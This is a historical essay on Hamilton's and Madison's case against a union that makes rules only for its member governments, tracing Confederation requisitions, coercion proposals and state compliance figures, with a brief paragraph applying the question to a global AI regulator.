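# Making Rules for States or for Individuals: The Federalist Argument and a Global AI Regulator

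## The American Confederation and the two ways a union can make rules

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton and James Madison argued that a union of states cannot work if it makes rules only for its member governments. Their example was their own country, where thirteen states had been united since 1781 under the Articles of Confederation. Congress mostly sent its decisions to the state governments and relied on them to act. Hamilton and Madison held that such a union could compel an unwilling member only by war, and that it should instead make rules for individuals and apply them through its own officers and courts. The Constitution, drafted in 1787, gave the union that power when it replaced the Articles in 1789. Later designers of international organisations have faced the same choice between making rules for governments and making rules for individuals.

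### Hamilton, Madison and *The Federalist*

Both men knew the Confederation from experience. Hamilton joined George Washington's staff in 1777, became Congress's receiver of taxes in New York in June 1782 and entered Congress that November, according to a chronology in the edition of his works at the Internet Archive. Madison represented Virginia in the same Congress. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024) records that in February 1783 both joined a committee of five that worked on an independent income for the union. Four years later both were delegates to the Philadelphia convention that drafted the Constitution.

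*The Federalist* is a series of 85 essays that Hamilton and Madison wrote with John Jay, a New York lawyer and diplomat, to defend the convention's proposed Constitution. Newspapers published the essays in 1787 and 1788 under the shared pseudonym "Publius". The three men addressed them to the people of New York, whose state convention had not yet voted on the Constitution. The essays were campaign writing, and Hamilton in particular had strong reason to make the Confederation look as bad as he could.

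Numbers 15 to 20 contain most of the argument about enforcement. Hamilton gave the reasoning in 15 and 16, and in 17 he answered the fear that the union would absorb the states' powers. Numbers 18 to 20, mainly Madison's work, review earlier confederacies from ancient Greece to the Netherlands. Hamilton returned to enforcement in 21, on the missing penalties and the unfairness of quotas, and in 27, on how people would come to obey federal law routinely. The University of Louisville's *On the Defects in the Articles of Confederation* sets out the passage in 23 where he argued that a government's means should be in proportion to its ends. Madison took up the limits of the new government in 39 and 45. In 39 he described the Constitution as "neither wholly national nor wholly federal", in the wording of the University of Louisville's *On Federalism and the Nature of the Union*. In 45 he argued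 that the states would keep most of the work of governing.

### What the Articles set up

Congress agreed on the text of the Articles of Confederation in November 1777. They took effect on 1 March 1781, when Maryland became the last state to sign. In Article III, the states enter into "a firm league of friendship". A league here means an association whose common decisions bind only member governments and which depends on those governments to carry them out. Under Article II, each state kept its "sovereignty, freedom and independence", along with every power that the Articles did not "expressly" delegate to Congress. Each legislature decided how to appoint its delegates to Congress and could recall them at any time, and each state had one vote regardless of size.

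Article IX gave this Congress many powers. It could decide on war and peace, make treaties, borrow money, regulate the coinage, run a post office between the states and settle disputes among them. The most serious decisions needed the agreement of nine states. But Congress could not tax, apart from charging postage, and it had no general power over trade.

The Confederation's money came from a common treasury, which the states were to fill in proportion to the value of their settled land and buildings (Article VIII). The taxes were to be "laid and levied by the authority and direction of the Legislatures". To raise soldiers, Congress set each state's quota in a demand that Article IX made "binding", and the state legislature then appointed the regimental officers and raised, clothed and armed the troops.

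Americans built a union like this partly because they had just rebelled against taxes voted by a distant parliament. Letting the state legislatures levy the taxes kept to the principle of the rebellion, as Macmillan's *Confederation and Taxation*, a history textbook, explains. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Articles of Confederation* (2006) adds that many of the Articles' designers held an older view of a state as a community, which a general government could destroy by going around it to reward or punish its members one by one.

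Article XIII required every state to "abide by the determinations of the United States in Congress assembled", but the Articles set no penalty for a state that did not. In *The Federalist 21*, Hamilton, writing as Publius, pointed out that Congress could neither fine a state nor suspend its privileges, and had no express authority to use force. Such authority was hard to infer, because Article II left to the states every power not "expressly" delegated to Congress. Amending the Articles to add it would not have been easy either, since all thirteen state legislatures had to agree.

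### One requisition, from Congress to the taxpayer

A requisition was Congress's demand for a state's share of money or troops. Late in 1782, Congress requisitioned two million dollars for the expenses of 1783. A committee with one member from each state divided the sum, and New York's share was 90,000 dollars, payable in four quarterly instalments from 1 April. The resolutions are in the collection Documenting the American South. The quotas were provisional because the Articles called for a valuation of land, and Congress did not settle on a plan for one until February 1783.

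The New York legislature then had to agree to Congress's demand. In February 1783 James Duane wrote to Hamilton from New York that the state Assembly had "agreed to the requisitions of Congress". This was good news, but the agreement raised no money by itself.

The legislature also had to pass a tax. Congress urged the states to lay taxes for the union separately from those for their own use, but it could not choose what to tax or at what rate. Most states relied on property and poll taxes, according to Financial History (2017). New York had no fixed schedule of taxable property, and its law let locally elected assessors decide each person's share. In a draft letter of August 1782, transcribed by the manuscript dealer Seth Kaller, Hamilton complained that the assessors' "personal friendships or dislikes" counted for more than property did.

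Collectors answered to the state once they had the money, so Congress asked each legislature for two further provisions. One would order the collectors to pay the union's tax to a receiver appointed by Congress's Superintendent of Finance. The other would let this receiver recover the money from a collector who held it back, under the same penalties as for state taxes. A legislature could put all of this in a single statute, but the requisition could not go forward until the legislature had decided each of these points.

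Hamilton held the receiver's post in New York for part of 1782, and his letters show how little an officer of the union could do there. When an earlier tax for the United States was about to come due that September, he wrote to the county treasurers that it was his duty "to urge" them to use their powers and personal influence on the collectors. His only other means of pressure was to publish what the state paid, which he did in the hope of shaming it. The threats came from Governor George Clinton, who had already warned the treasurers that he would enforce the penalty under New York law on officers who neglected the work.

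Under the Confederation, a farmer who refused to pay a tax broke a state law, and state officers pursued him. If the state legislature passed no tax, he owed the union nothing, and Congress had nobody to take to court. Publius wrote in *The Federalist 15* that Congress's requisitions were in theory laws that bound the states, but in practice "mere recommendations". Fully carrying out any important measure required "the concurrence of thirteen distinct sovereign wills".

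Congress tried to overcome the difficulty with more exact wording. In a later requisition, also in Documenting the American South, it told each legislature what its act of compliance had to contain, including a promise to collect any shortfall in coin after 1 July 1787. In another, held by the Library of Congress, it reserved certain benefits for citizens of states whose legislatures had passed a complying act. But both requisitions still depended on the states to legislate.

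Hamilton called this way of governing "legislation for states". A requisition is a clear example of a rule addressed to governments, because it takes effect only if a member government acts on it.

### The same tax as a direct rule

A direct rule binds people or firms without any further act by their government. Suppose that Congress, now under the Constitution, wants the same 90,000 dollars from New York and passes a tax law to raise it. A federal officer assesses the farmer and collects the tax from him. If the farmer refuses to pay, the officer takes him to a court that applies federal law. The New York legislature has no step to perform, so it cannot stop the tax by doing nothing. Hamilton meant this when he wrote in *The Federalist 16* that the union "must stand in need of no intermediate legislations".

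The farmer might notice little difference. In number 36 of *The Federalist Papers* (Toronto Metropolitan University), Hamilton suggested that Congress could adopt each state's own method of laying and collecting such a tax, with the states' shares fixed by a census. This partly addressed a practical worry about direct taxation, the cost and nuisance of two sets of tax officers. Robert Morris, the Superintendent of Finance, had admitted to Hamilton in 1782 that a double set was "indeed an evil", but thought it worth bearing. The assessor's questions could be the same as before, but a farmer who refused would now be breaking federal law instead of state law.

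Hamilton meant to raise most of the union's revenue more simply, through duties on imports and other goods. These need no quotas, since each person pays according to what he buys.

Congress had already asked for import duties twice, and its requests show that a rule can fall between the two kinds. In February 1781 it asked the state legislatures to pass laws giving it the power to levy the duties. *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, recounts that Congress removed a provision letting it appoint the collectors before it sent the request. Rhode Island's refusal was enough to block the measure.

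The 1783 proposal, which came from a committee that included Hamilton and Madison, would have had merchants pay a tax set by Congress, with control of the collectors split between Congress and the states. Under the terms reprinted by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, the states would appoint the collectors, but only Congress could remove them, and Congress could make an appointment itself if a state failed to do so within a month. This proposal also failed, after New York attached conditions in 1786 that Congress would not accept. Where a scheme falls between the two kinds of rule depends on who appoints and dismisses the officers as well as on who writes the rule.

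### Powers of Congress that already reached persons

Hamilton acknowledged in *The Federalist 15* that the Confederation's fault, legislation for states, "does not run through all the powers delegated to the Union", but he wrote that it governed the ones on which the rest depended. Madison listed exceptions in *The Federalist 40*. Congress already acted on individuals in cases of piracy and captured ships, through the post office and the coinage, in trade with Native Americans and in certain disputes over land grants. His strongest example was the court-martial, which could sentence a soldier to death without a jury or a civil magistrate. The Center for the Study of Federalism therefore overstates the limit when it says that Congress could address none of its legislation to individual citizens. Madison was defending the convention against the charge that it had exceeded its instructions,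 so it helped him to show that direct rule was nothing new. Still, most of his examples appear in the text of Article IX.

Disputes over captured ships are the most instructive example. During the war, private owners armed their vessels to seize British ships, and a state court decided whether each capture was lawful and who got the proceeds. The loser could appeal to Congress, and from 1780 to a special Court of Appeals in Cases of Capture. These judgments concerned named owners and crews, and no legislature had to approve them. But in 1779 a Pennsylvania court refused to follow Congress's decision in the case of the sloop *Active*, and Congress let the matter drop. When Congress set up the new court the next year, members removed a clause that would have obliged state courts to obey it, and then voted down even a request that the states pass laws to that effect, according to the Federal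 Judicial Center's *Court of Appeals in Cases of Capture, 1780-1789*.

One dispute passed through both systems. In October 1777 a New Hampshire privateer captured the *Lusanna*, a ship with Massachusetts owners, and a New Hampshire jury awarded the ship and its cargo to the captors. The Court of Appeals reversed the decision in September 1783. The owners tried to collect through the state courts but got nothing. After the Constitution took effect they sued again in the new federal courts, which awarded them damages, and in 1795 the Supreme Court upheld the award but reduced it. When the captors ignored the order to pay, Justice William Cushing issued warrants for their arrest. That seems to have settled the matter, although one of them may never have paid in full, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Penhallow v. Doane's Administrators*.

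The judgment of 1783 named individuals, like the later one, but the union had no officer who could arrest them. A rule can thus be direct on paper and still depend on the states in practice. MacMahon points out in *The Revolutionary War Prize Cases* that some framers of the Constitution had learned this first-hand as judges in such cases.

The exceptions also help explain Hamilton's qualification. Under the Articles, a court-martial could sentence a soldier to death on the union's authority alone, but Congress depended on the state legislatures to recruit him and raise most of the money for his pay.

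The same choice now arises for advanced AI. A global AI body could make rules for governments, each of which would have to pass and enforce its own law. Or it could itself license and penalise the developers of the most capable models and the owners of compute, the specialised chips and data centres those models run on. The question is whether the second kind of body would escape the Confederation's problem, and whether doing so would turn it into a general government, with powers over most areas of life.

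## Why rules addressed to governments end in force

Hamilton's objection to legislation for states concerns what a union can do after a state disobeys. The reasoning in *The Federalist 15* runs like this:

1. A law needs a sanction, meaning a penalty for disobedience. Without one it is only advice.
2. A government can inflict a penalty in two ways only: through courts and their officers, or through military force.
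3. Courts can carry out their judgments only against persons.
4. A penalty on a state therefore requires military force.
5. Military force against a state is war.

Publius concluded from these steps that if a union has authority only over its member governments, "every breach of the laws must involve a state of war".

The steps apply only once a state has disobeyed. If the states always did what Congress asked, the lack of a penalty would do no harm, so Hamilton needed a separate claim that states will not reliably comply voluntarily. Madison made the two claims separately in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a letter of 24 October 1787. He wrote that voluntary observance by every member "could never be hoped for" and that compulsory observance "could evidently never be reduced to practice". Proof that states ignored requisitions would support Madison's first claim, but it would not show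 that a union has no peaceful way to compel them.

### Why states might not comply on their own

Hamilton expected governments to behave worse than individuals. When a group does something shameful, its members share the blame, so each feels it less. People who hold power also resent outside control. State leaders would judge each of Congress's measures by their own convenience, even if they had no right to, and with little knowledge of the national situation behind it.

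In *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, his April 1787 notes on the Confederation's failings, Madison gave his own reasons why states might not comply. Any general measure burdens some states more than others. Politicians seeking popularity will exaggerate the unfairness, or suspect it where there is none. A state willing to pay may also hold back because it does not trust the others to pay. Madison compared the union to a state where nobody would expect much obedience, because its laws were only recommendations to its citizens or its counties could reconsider each law before carrying it out.

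States may fail to comply for at least two reasons, distrust and self-interest. A state that would pay if the others paid might need only reliable news of their payments, though that news could give it a reason to stop if it showed that the others were behind. Such news would not sway a state that gains by defaulting whatever the others do, and only this second case plainly calls for a penalty.

Hamilton also limited the claim. He saw "nothing absurd or impracticable" in a league between independent nations for purposes set out in a treaty that fixed every detail of time, place and quantity. He acknowledged that nations kept or broke such treaties as it suited them, citing the European alliances of the early eighteenth century that had collapsed almost as soon as they were formed, but he conceded that the arrangement was at least consistent. He thought it hopeless for a common council to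 keep making new demands at its own discretion, as Congress did with requisitions, while independent governments decided whether to meet them. His pessimism about voluntary compliance therefore applies most to open-ended and burdensome demands, and less to a fixed duty that suits every member.

### Whether a court can compel a state

The premise that a law needs a penalty is partly a matter of definition, and Hamilton did not believe that penalties alone keep people obedient. In a speech to the Philadelphia convention on 18 June 1787, reported in Madison's notes in the Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention*, he listed five supports of government: interest, the love of power, habitual attachment, force, and influence, by which he meant the honours and paid posts a government can hand out. People may therefore obey a rule that carries no penalty. Hamilton's answer was that in America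 all the other supports favoured the states. Citizens saw their state government every day and got justice and protection from it, while Congress was remote. In his own notes for the speech, also at the Quill Project, he had already divided force into "coertion of laws" and "coertion of arms", more than five months before he published the distinction.

A court can hear a case against a state and rule on it, and Hamilton did not deny this. The difficulty is enforcing the ruling. If a creditor wins a case against a farmer, a sheriff can seize the farmer's cattle. But a state has its own sheriffs and militia, and a judge has no comparable force to send against them. Madison had the same worry about the courts of the new Constitution. He told Jefferson that a state prepared to violate the union's powers "would not be very ready to obey a Judicial decree", and the union would be back to using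 force.

One judgment against a state did take effect without force. A court formed under the Articles rejected Connecticut's claim to land in Pennsylvania, and Connecticut acquiesced. In a speech to the convention on 19 June, also reproduced by the Quill Project, Madison said that Congress had given Connecticut public land "to bribe her acquiescence". He could think of no other motive for the grant, but this was a suspicion, and he was arguing that the Confederation was feeble. If he was right, a union can also pay a state to obey, a peaceful option that Hamilton left out. Doing so is expensive and gives other states a reason to threaten disobedience.

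### Fines, suspended privileges and trade bans

Publius listed fines and suspended privileges among the powers Congress lacked. These penalties seem to involve neither a court nor an army. If they work against states, the argument has a gap, because courts and arms are not the only means of enforcement.

Fines do little to make a state pay. A state that has withheld 90,000 dollars from the common treasury can withhold the fine too, and someone then has to take the money by force. Hamilton reminded the convention that the Amphictyonic Council, a league of ancient Greek peoples, had been able to fine its members, and that its decrees had become "mere signals of war". A fine is a stronger penalty if the union already owes the state money, because the union can keep that money.

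A union can suspend a state's privileges without entering the state, because it only has to stop giving something. Congress made a small attempt at this when it reserved certain benefits of a requisition for citizens of complying states. But such a penalty is only as strong as the state's need for what it loses, and the Confederation had little to withhold. Some states did not even value their vote in Congress much. Madison complained on 19 June that the smaller states often left their seats empty, which delayed public business, and that Delaware had at one time sent two Pennsylvanians and a man from New Jersey, presumably to save money. Expulsion would have been an even weaker penalty for a state that wanted to stop paying, because it would have freed the state from its duty to pay.

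Trade bans are a more serious candidate for enforcing rules on states. Edmund Randolph, the governor of Virginia, told the convention on 16 June that coercion could work through trade or by an army, according to another delegate's notes at the Quill Project. Congress had considered both during the war. Ruppert (2015), in *Coercive Powers Amendment*, traces the idea to New York, whose Assembly proposed in October 1780 that Congress have the commander in chief march troops into any state that fell short of its quota of men, money or provisions and compel it to make up the difference. A convention at Hartford adopted the proposal in November, but only for 1780 and 1781. James Warren of Massachusetts complained to Samuel Adams about a plan to oblige states to pay "by the point of the Bayonet". The proposal went to a committee of Congress that included Madison, and got no further.

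Congress returned to the subject in March 1781, days after the Articles took effect, and asked a committee of three to plan how to enforce its decisions. Varnum, Madison and Duane proposed an additional article in *Amendment to Give Congress Coercive Power over the States and Their Citizens*, and the draft is largely in Madison's handwriting. If a state refused or neglected its duties, the article would let Congress use force against it by sea or land, seize the ships and goods of the state or any of its citizens, and cut off its trade with other states and foreign countries. The penalties would last until the state complied or paid full compensation. The committee held that Congress already had an implied power to enforce the Articles, but wanted it in writing so that nobody could dispute its legality and the states would know the penalties in advance.

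A month later Madison sent the draft to Thomas Jefferson, then governor of Virginia, with a letter explaining how it would work (*The Writings, vol. 1*). He was angry with Delaware, which had refused to join an embargo on exports and had grown richer at the expense of the states that kept to it. He thought that with a regular army in the field, a small detachment "acting under civil authority" could persuade any state to hand over its supplies. Using ships would be easier, because most states depended so much on trade that "two or three vessels of force" would make it their interest to obey. If a state had little foreign trade, Congress could forbid its neighbours to deal with it, and use ships against their trade too if they did not comply.

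That last provision shows a weakness of trade bans. A union that wants to cut off one state needs the other states to keep to the ban, and each of them loses business by doing so. Delaware's conduct over the embargo was a warning that they might break it. Madison's remedy was to coerce the neighbours too, although they might have paid their own quotas in full.

Congress never tested the plan. In July 1781 a committee with a member from each state replaced it with a much milder report, which would have let Congress lay wartime embargoes of up to sixty days on all the states together and would have set aside the taxes that states voted for the union. That report also came to nothing. The episode is good evidence of what Madison believed in 1781, but it doesn't show whether two or three ships would have been enough.

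The 1781 scheme helps sort the possible penalties. Blockading ports and seizing cargoes takes armed ships, so these measures count as armed coercion even if nobody fires a shot. The union can close its own markets, withhold its money or suspend a vote without armed force. Hamilton's two categories leave out these milder penalties, and he was wrong that every breach must lead to war. His phrase "in the last resort" is a partial answer, because a state that chooses to do without the benefit still has not obeyed, and the union must then give up or use something stronger. How often this happens depends on whether the union controls anything its members badly need, and the Confederation controlled very little.

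### Two ways for a confederacy to die

In *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton argued that using arms against a defaulting state would usually lead to war, because the state would rarely be isolated. Sending a few ships against one small, isolated state might look more like police work, but several states would usually be behind at once, and their common situation would lead them to defend one another. A large state could also win over its neighbours by warning that the union threatened everybody's liberty. Its leaders might have planned the default to escape outside control, and sounded out allies in advance. If they found none among the other states, foreign powers would be glad to help divide a union whose strength they feared.

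Hamilton argued that once fighting began, pride and resentment would carry both sides further than they had intended, and the first such war would probably dissolve the union. He called this the confederacy's "violent death". The union could avoid it only with an army large enough to overawe the biggest states. He did not believe the union could pay for one, and he thought that if it could, the result would be military despotism. He added that other confederacies had seldom tried force except against their weaker members, and that these attempts had usually led to civil war.

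A confederacy could also end without war, and Hamilton considered this the "more natural" end. The states that had paid would find it easier to copy the states that had not than to fight them, and then "the guilt of all would thus become the security of all". In *The Federalist 15* he described how this had already begun. The states complied to different degrees at first, then those that had done most asked why they should carry more than their share, and one after another they withdrew their support. The process needs no ill will or plot, and it can start from small differences between members.

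Hamilton had stronger evidence for the quiet ending than for the violent one. The quiet ending was his account of what Americans had recently lived through. The violent ending was a forecast for the Confederation, since Congress had never adopted the proposals to send troops against defaulting states. But the two are connected, because if everyone expects enforcement to start a war, nobody will enforce the rules and states can safely default.

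Even a union that was ready to use force would struggle to tell when force was justified. Suppose New York pays 30,000 dollars of the 90,000 it owes and says the war has left it unable to find the rest. Before sending troops, Congress must decide whether this is true. Hamilton thought it would often be impossible to tell whether a shortfall came from "disinclination, or inability". A state could always plead poverty, and only in a flagrant case could Congress be sure enough to justify force. Each decision would also give the majority in Congress a chance to excuse its friends and punish its opponents.

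The plea might well be true, because Congress had no good way to set the quotas. Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 21* that neither the value of land nor the number of people measured what a state could afford. He compared two New York counties, Kings on Long Island and Montgomery on the frontier. Kings was much richer in proportion to its land and population. A union that collected every quota in full would therefore badly overcharge some of its members. Hamilton expected those members to leave eventually, so on his view even successful compulsion would have broken up the Confederation.

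The point about inability applies only to rules that require a government to produce something, a limit Hamilton did not discuss. The Articles also forbade certain acts, such as keeping troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress, and no state could plausibly claim that it was unable to refrain. States broke these rules as well. Madison told the convention that Massachusetts had raised troops without informing Congress, and that Virginia and Maryland had made an agreement without asking permission. Congress could establish such breaches fairly easily, but it still had no penalty to impose.

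### Madison's change of mind

Hamilton had given up on force against states by July 1782. In an essay of that month, which Ruppert quotes, he wrote that "Force cannot effect it", because the fighting would usually be between rival groups of states rather than between the union and a single state. Madison took longer. In *Vices*, in April 1787, he still described coercion as essential to government and named the lack of it as one of the Confederation's chief defects. He wrote that the designers of the Articles had mistakenly trusted the good faith and honour of the state legislatures, and that the union was therefore no more than a treaty of friendship, trade and alliance between independent states. He did not specify there whether coercion should fall on states or on people, so the passage is consistent with his plan of 1781.

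On 29 May 1787 Randolph presented the convention with the Virginia Plan, the first full proposal for a new government. Its sixth resolution, as given in Madison's *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, would have empowered the national legislature "to call forth the force of the Union" against any member "failing to fulfill its duty". According to an editor's note, the plan's resolutions are in Madison's handwriting, but he may only have been copying them into his notes, so this does not prove that he wrote the clause or wanted it.

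Two days later he spoke against it. By his own account at the Quill Project, he said that the more he reflected on force, the more he doubted "the practicability, the justice and the efficacy of it" when a union applied it to people "collectively and not individually". An attack on a state would look "more like a declaration of war, than an infliction of ...", and the state would probably consider itself free of all its earlier agreements. He hoped the delegates could design a system that made such force unnecessary, and moved to postpone the clause. They agreed without dissent. In his notes he added and then crossed out some words that seem to have left room for reviving the clause if experience showed a need for it.

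Madison said little about justice in his 1781 letter sending Jefferson that year's draft. Under the draft, a merchant who had paid all his taxes could have lost a ship because his state's legislature had passed no tax law. By October 1787 Madison was telling Jefferson that compulsion of states brought "equal calamities to the innocent & the guilty". This objection holds even if the union wins the war. It also applies to a bloodless blockade and, to some extent, to any trade ban, because the people who suffer may have had no say in their government's decision.

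By 1787 Madison still believed in coercion, but he thought it should be used against individuals rather than states. Why he changed his mind is less clear. In 1781 he had counted on a regular army already in the field, but the war was over by 1787. The delegates that year could also consider a government that acted on individuals, whereas in 1781 the Articles had only just come into force.

### The New Jersey Plan

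The clause on force returned within three weeks in a rival plan, which William Paterson of New Jersey presented on 15 June on behalf of delegates who wanted to amend the Articles instead of replacing them. The plan, as recorded by the Quill Project, would have kept requisitions but relied on them less, giving Congress its own income from import duties, stamps and postage. If a state did not meet a requisition on time, Congress could pass laws to collect the money inside that state. If a state, "or any body of men in any State", opposed or prevented the execution of Congress's acts or treaties, the federal executive could call out the power of the other states to compel obedience.

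The New Jersey Plan was therefore not a pure case of legislation for states. If a state government merely failed to pay, Congress would collect from the taxpayers directly, and troops would come in only if somebody obstructed Congress. Paterson used this in his defence, arguing that his plan too could act on individuals. He also argued that no government has any energy on paper alone, and that every government needs a small standing force. Coercion would be no harder under his plan than under Randolph's, he said, because its success depended on how much power the government had, whether that power came from states or from individuals.

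Randolph answered on 16 June, according to the Quill Project's record of the debate, that a general government could work only by coercing states or by making laws for individuals. He called coercion "impracticable, expensive, cruel to individuals". He said it would also accustom soldiers to killing their fellow citizens and taking their property, which would make them useful to an ambitious leader. Randolph himself had introduced a clause for coercing states less than three weeks before. Hamilton added on 18 June that the new duties would not raise enough money, so Congress would have to requisition the rest from the states, and one state's default would again encourage others.

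On 19 June, according to the Quill Project's text of his speech, Madison warned the small states that the coercion in the plan "can never be exerted but on themselves", because the large states would be too strong for it. He compared it to a cobweb, which could hold the weak but "would be the sport of the strong". He also argued that when one party breaks a treaty, the others may treat the whole treaty as dissolved unless they prefer to compel the offender, and that the Articles contained no express agreement to use force. He considered New Jersey a poor advocate because it had openly refused a requisition. When Congress sent a deputation to protest, the state's legislature withdrew the refusal but passed no act to comply.

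These replies are strong objections to using troops, but they do not rule out direct collection in defaulting states, the more original part of Paterson's plan. Direct collection had its own weaknesses. Congress would start to collect only after a default, in the state whose government was least likely to help. It would need the consent of a set number of states each time, and the draft left that number blank. Offences against the new revenue laws would be tried first in state courts, with an appeal to a federal court, and Madison asked what use an appeal would be after a state court had acquitted someone.

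The delegates then voted to proceed with the Virginia Plan, by seven states to three with Maryland divided. The vote is weak evidence of what they thought about coercion, because the plans also differed over how many votes each state would have. Madison noted that New Jersey and Delaware opposed a national government mainly because its supporters wanted representation by population. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina predicted that if New Jersey got an equal vote, it would drop its scruples and join the national system.

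## How far the states complied, and what that shows

The Confederation's accounts are the main evidence for the claim that states would not reliably meet the union's demands voluntarily, but they are hard to use. In *The Power of the Purse*, a history of the union's finances, Ferguson (1961) calls the Treasury's records for these years "obscure, contradictory". Congress also asked for some of the money more than once, which makes it easy to count the same money twice.

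### What Congress asked for and what it got

| Requisition | Dollars | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| October 1781 | 8,000,000 | Coin |
| 1782, for interest on loans | 1,200,000 | Coin, which a state could pay to its own citizens |
| Late 1782, for 1783 | 2,000,000 | Four quarterly payments; New York's share was 90,000 |
| April 1784 | about 2,670,000 | Part of the 1781 sum; up to a quarter in indents |
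| September 1785 | 3,000,000 | Part of the 1781 sum; up to two-thirds in indents |
| August 1786 | 3,777,062 | 2,170,430 in coin, the rest in indents |
| 1787 | 2,900,000 | 1,200,000 in coin, the rest in indents |

Most of these terms come from Ferguson, and the details for 1783 and 1786 from Documenting the American South. Indents were certificates that public creditors received for the interest the union owed them. A creditor could pay his taxes with them, and his state could then hand them to the Treasury in place of coin. Until 1787 Congress credited a state for indents only if it also sent coin. In 1785 no state met the terms of the 1784 demand.

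An early account in Documenting the American South records payments of 422,161 dollars, about 5 per cent of the eight million requested from the states. Rhode Island had paid about 17 per cent of its quota, Massachusetts 7 per cent and New Hampshire less than 1 per cent. New York had paid 8,984 dollars, through Hamilton and another receiver. The account records no payments from Delaware, Georgia or the Carolinas. New York and Georgia had a good excuse. The British held their most important economic areas for much of the war, according to Grubb (2008) in *The Distribution of Congressional Spending During the American Revolution, 1775-1780*.

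More money came in later. A 1786 circular from Congress's Board of Treasury to the states, also in Documenting the American South, put all requisitions since September 1782 at 11,977,062 dollars and payments up to 30 June 1786 at about 3,454,000, or 29 per cent. But the requisitions included Congress's demand of August 1786, which came after the period covered by the payments. Without that demand, the states had paid about 42 per cent. The account also seems to omit the two million dollars for 1783. The text of the 1785 requisition, held by the Library of Congress, lists that whole sum as still remaining.

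The payments covered little more than the cost of running the government. By the Board's figures, the coin that reached the Treasury from the end of 1783 to June 1786 exceeded the ordinary cost of government by only 39,032 dollars. Congress stopped paying interest on its debt to France after 1785 and missed the first instalments of principal in 1787.

### The 663 dollars

The requisition of August 1786 is the standard example of the system's failure. Writers often say that Congress demanded 3.8 million dollars and the states paid 663 dollars, as an essay from the Heritage Foundation does. Johnson, in *Homage to Clio*, takes the 663 dollar figure from the historian Roger Brown's *Redeeming the Republic* (1993), which relies on Treasury reports that stop at 31 March 1787, three months after the money was due. In September 1787 the Board reported no receipts, "No State having complied with the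 terms of it". Johnson thinks the Board's report differs from Brown's figure because of the credit given for earlier state spending. Financial History (2015) gives a third figure of 2 per cent, which would be about 75,000 dollars.

The 663 dollars covers only one requisition over eight months, not everything the states paid in the Confederation's last years. According to Ferguson, after Congress stopped insisting on coin, the states sent the Treasury indents worth about 370,000 dollars in 1787 and 1,042,000 in 1788. Still, by any of these counts, the states responded dismally to the demand of 1786. About four-fifths of the coin was meant for foreign lenders, so very little would have come back to the citizens who paid.

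The states were also paying some of the union's debt directly. By 1786 Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland had taken over nearly nine million dollars of it, almost a third of the principal, mostly by giving creditors state securities in exchange for federal ones. Pennsylvania owed 371,000 dollars a year in interest on the part it took over, which was more than its quota of indents. In 1787 the Board presumed that the states had paid all the interest on the domestic debt up to the end of 1785, in some form of paper. The Treasury's receipts therefore understate how much the states contributed toward the common debt. But the states decided which creditors to pay, and they generally favored their own citizens.

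### Thirteen equal states

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from its benefits, even those who didn't help pay for it. Defence against Britain was a public good for the states. Dougherty and Cain (1997) used this idea in *Marginal cost sharing and the Articles of Confederation* to explain why rational states would not share costs as the Articles intended.

Suppose Congress asks each of thirteen equal states to pay 1 unit, and each unit paid produces a benefit of 2 units, which all thirteen share equally. A state that pays gets back 2/13 of a unit from its own payment, so it loses 11/13. If *k* other states pay, a state that withholds receives 2*k*/13, while a state that pays ends up with 2(*k* + 1)/13 − 1, which is 11/13 less however many others pay.

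If all thirteen states pay, each receives 2 for the 1 it pays, a gain of 1. If one stops paying, its gain rises to 24/13, or about 1.85, and the gain of each of the other twelve falls to about 0.85. Every state has the same reason to stop, but if all do, none gains anything.

The states were unequal, but this does little to explain why they paid. A state would pay out of self-interest only if it received more than half of the total benefit, and at most one state can do that. Dougherty (2000), in *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods*, similarly concludes that typically at most one state should be expected to contribute.

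In this example, a state does better by withholding whether or not the others have paid. Edmund Randolph seems to have suspected as much when he called the likely default of other states "the pretext" for every state's non-compliance. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut said instead that some states had paid at first and stopped on "seeing that they were left to bear the whole burden". Such states would never have started paying in the example, which treats a requisition as a single event. But Congress made a new demand almost every year, so a state might pay for as long as the others did.

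### Why the states paid as much as they did

Dougherty (2000), in *State Contributions and Private Interests*, notes that more states contributed than the theory of public goods predicts. If the model fully explained their behavior, the Treasury should have received almost nothing from the start. Dougherty suggests that states contributed because Congress's spending also brought them benefits that other states did not share. In the example above, a payment becomes worth making if it brings the payer a local benefit of more than 11/13.

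He tested this by comparing the states' contributions with how close the Continental army was and how much of the public debt their citizens held. On both measures, states were more likely to fill their quotas when they stood to benefit. He later studied how states responded to requests for troops in *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009). The Constitution's supporters had claimed that states contributed when the army protected their own interests, while its opponents, the Anti-Federalists, had claimed that states contributed out of duty to the union. The results mostly fitted the supporters' claim.

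Grubb's work on the war's finances shows how uneven the local benefits could be. Congress set quotas roughly by population but spent where the fighting was. Grubb crudely estimates that, of the about 200 million paper dollars Congress issued up to 1779, some 10 million went into New England in the first year of the war and the rest into the middle states. The southern states received almost none, though they were liable for their share.

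These are correlations, and the first has more than one possible explanation. A nearby army protects a state, buys its farmers' crops and makes the danger obvious to its legislators, so urgency could produce the same pattern as self-interest. But local self-interest also fits what happened after the war. Dougherty (2000), in *The History of State Compliance*, finds that the states were then better able to raise money but less willing to hand it over. By then most of the army had gone home, and the largest demands for coin were to pay foreign creditors.

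### Whether the shortfall was a fault

The economist Russell Sobel defended the Articles in 1999. Dougherty (2001), in *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, replied that Sobel had denied the collective-action problem, and that the states could make sizeable contributions even under a badly designed system. Dougherty judged the system by whether the states ended up with too little of the goods they wanted in common.

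In his 2002 reply, Sobel granted that the Articles were imperfect but held that state contributions were, and still are, better than direct federal taxation. A later article with a similar view, *The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?*, counts Congress's difficulty in raising money as a benefit because it kept the central government small.

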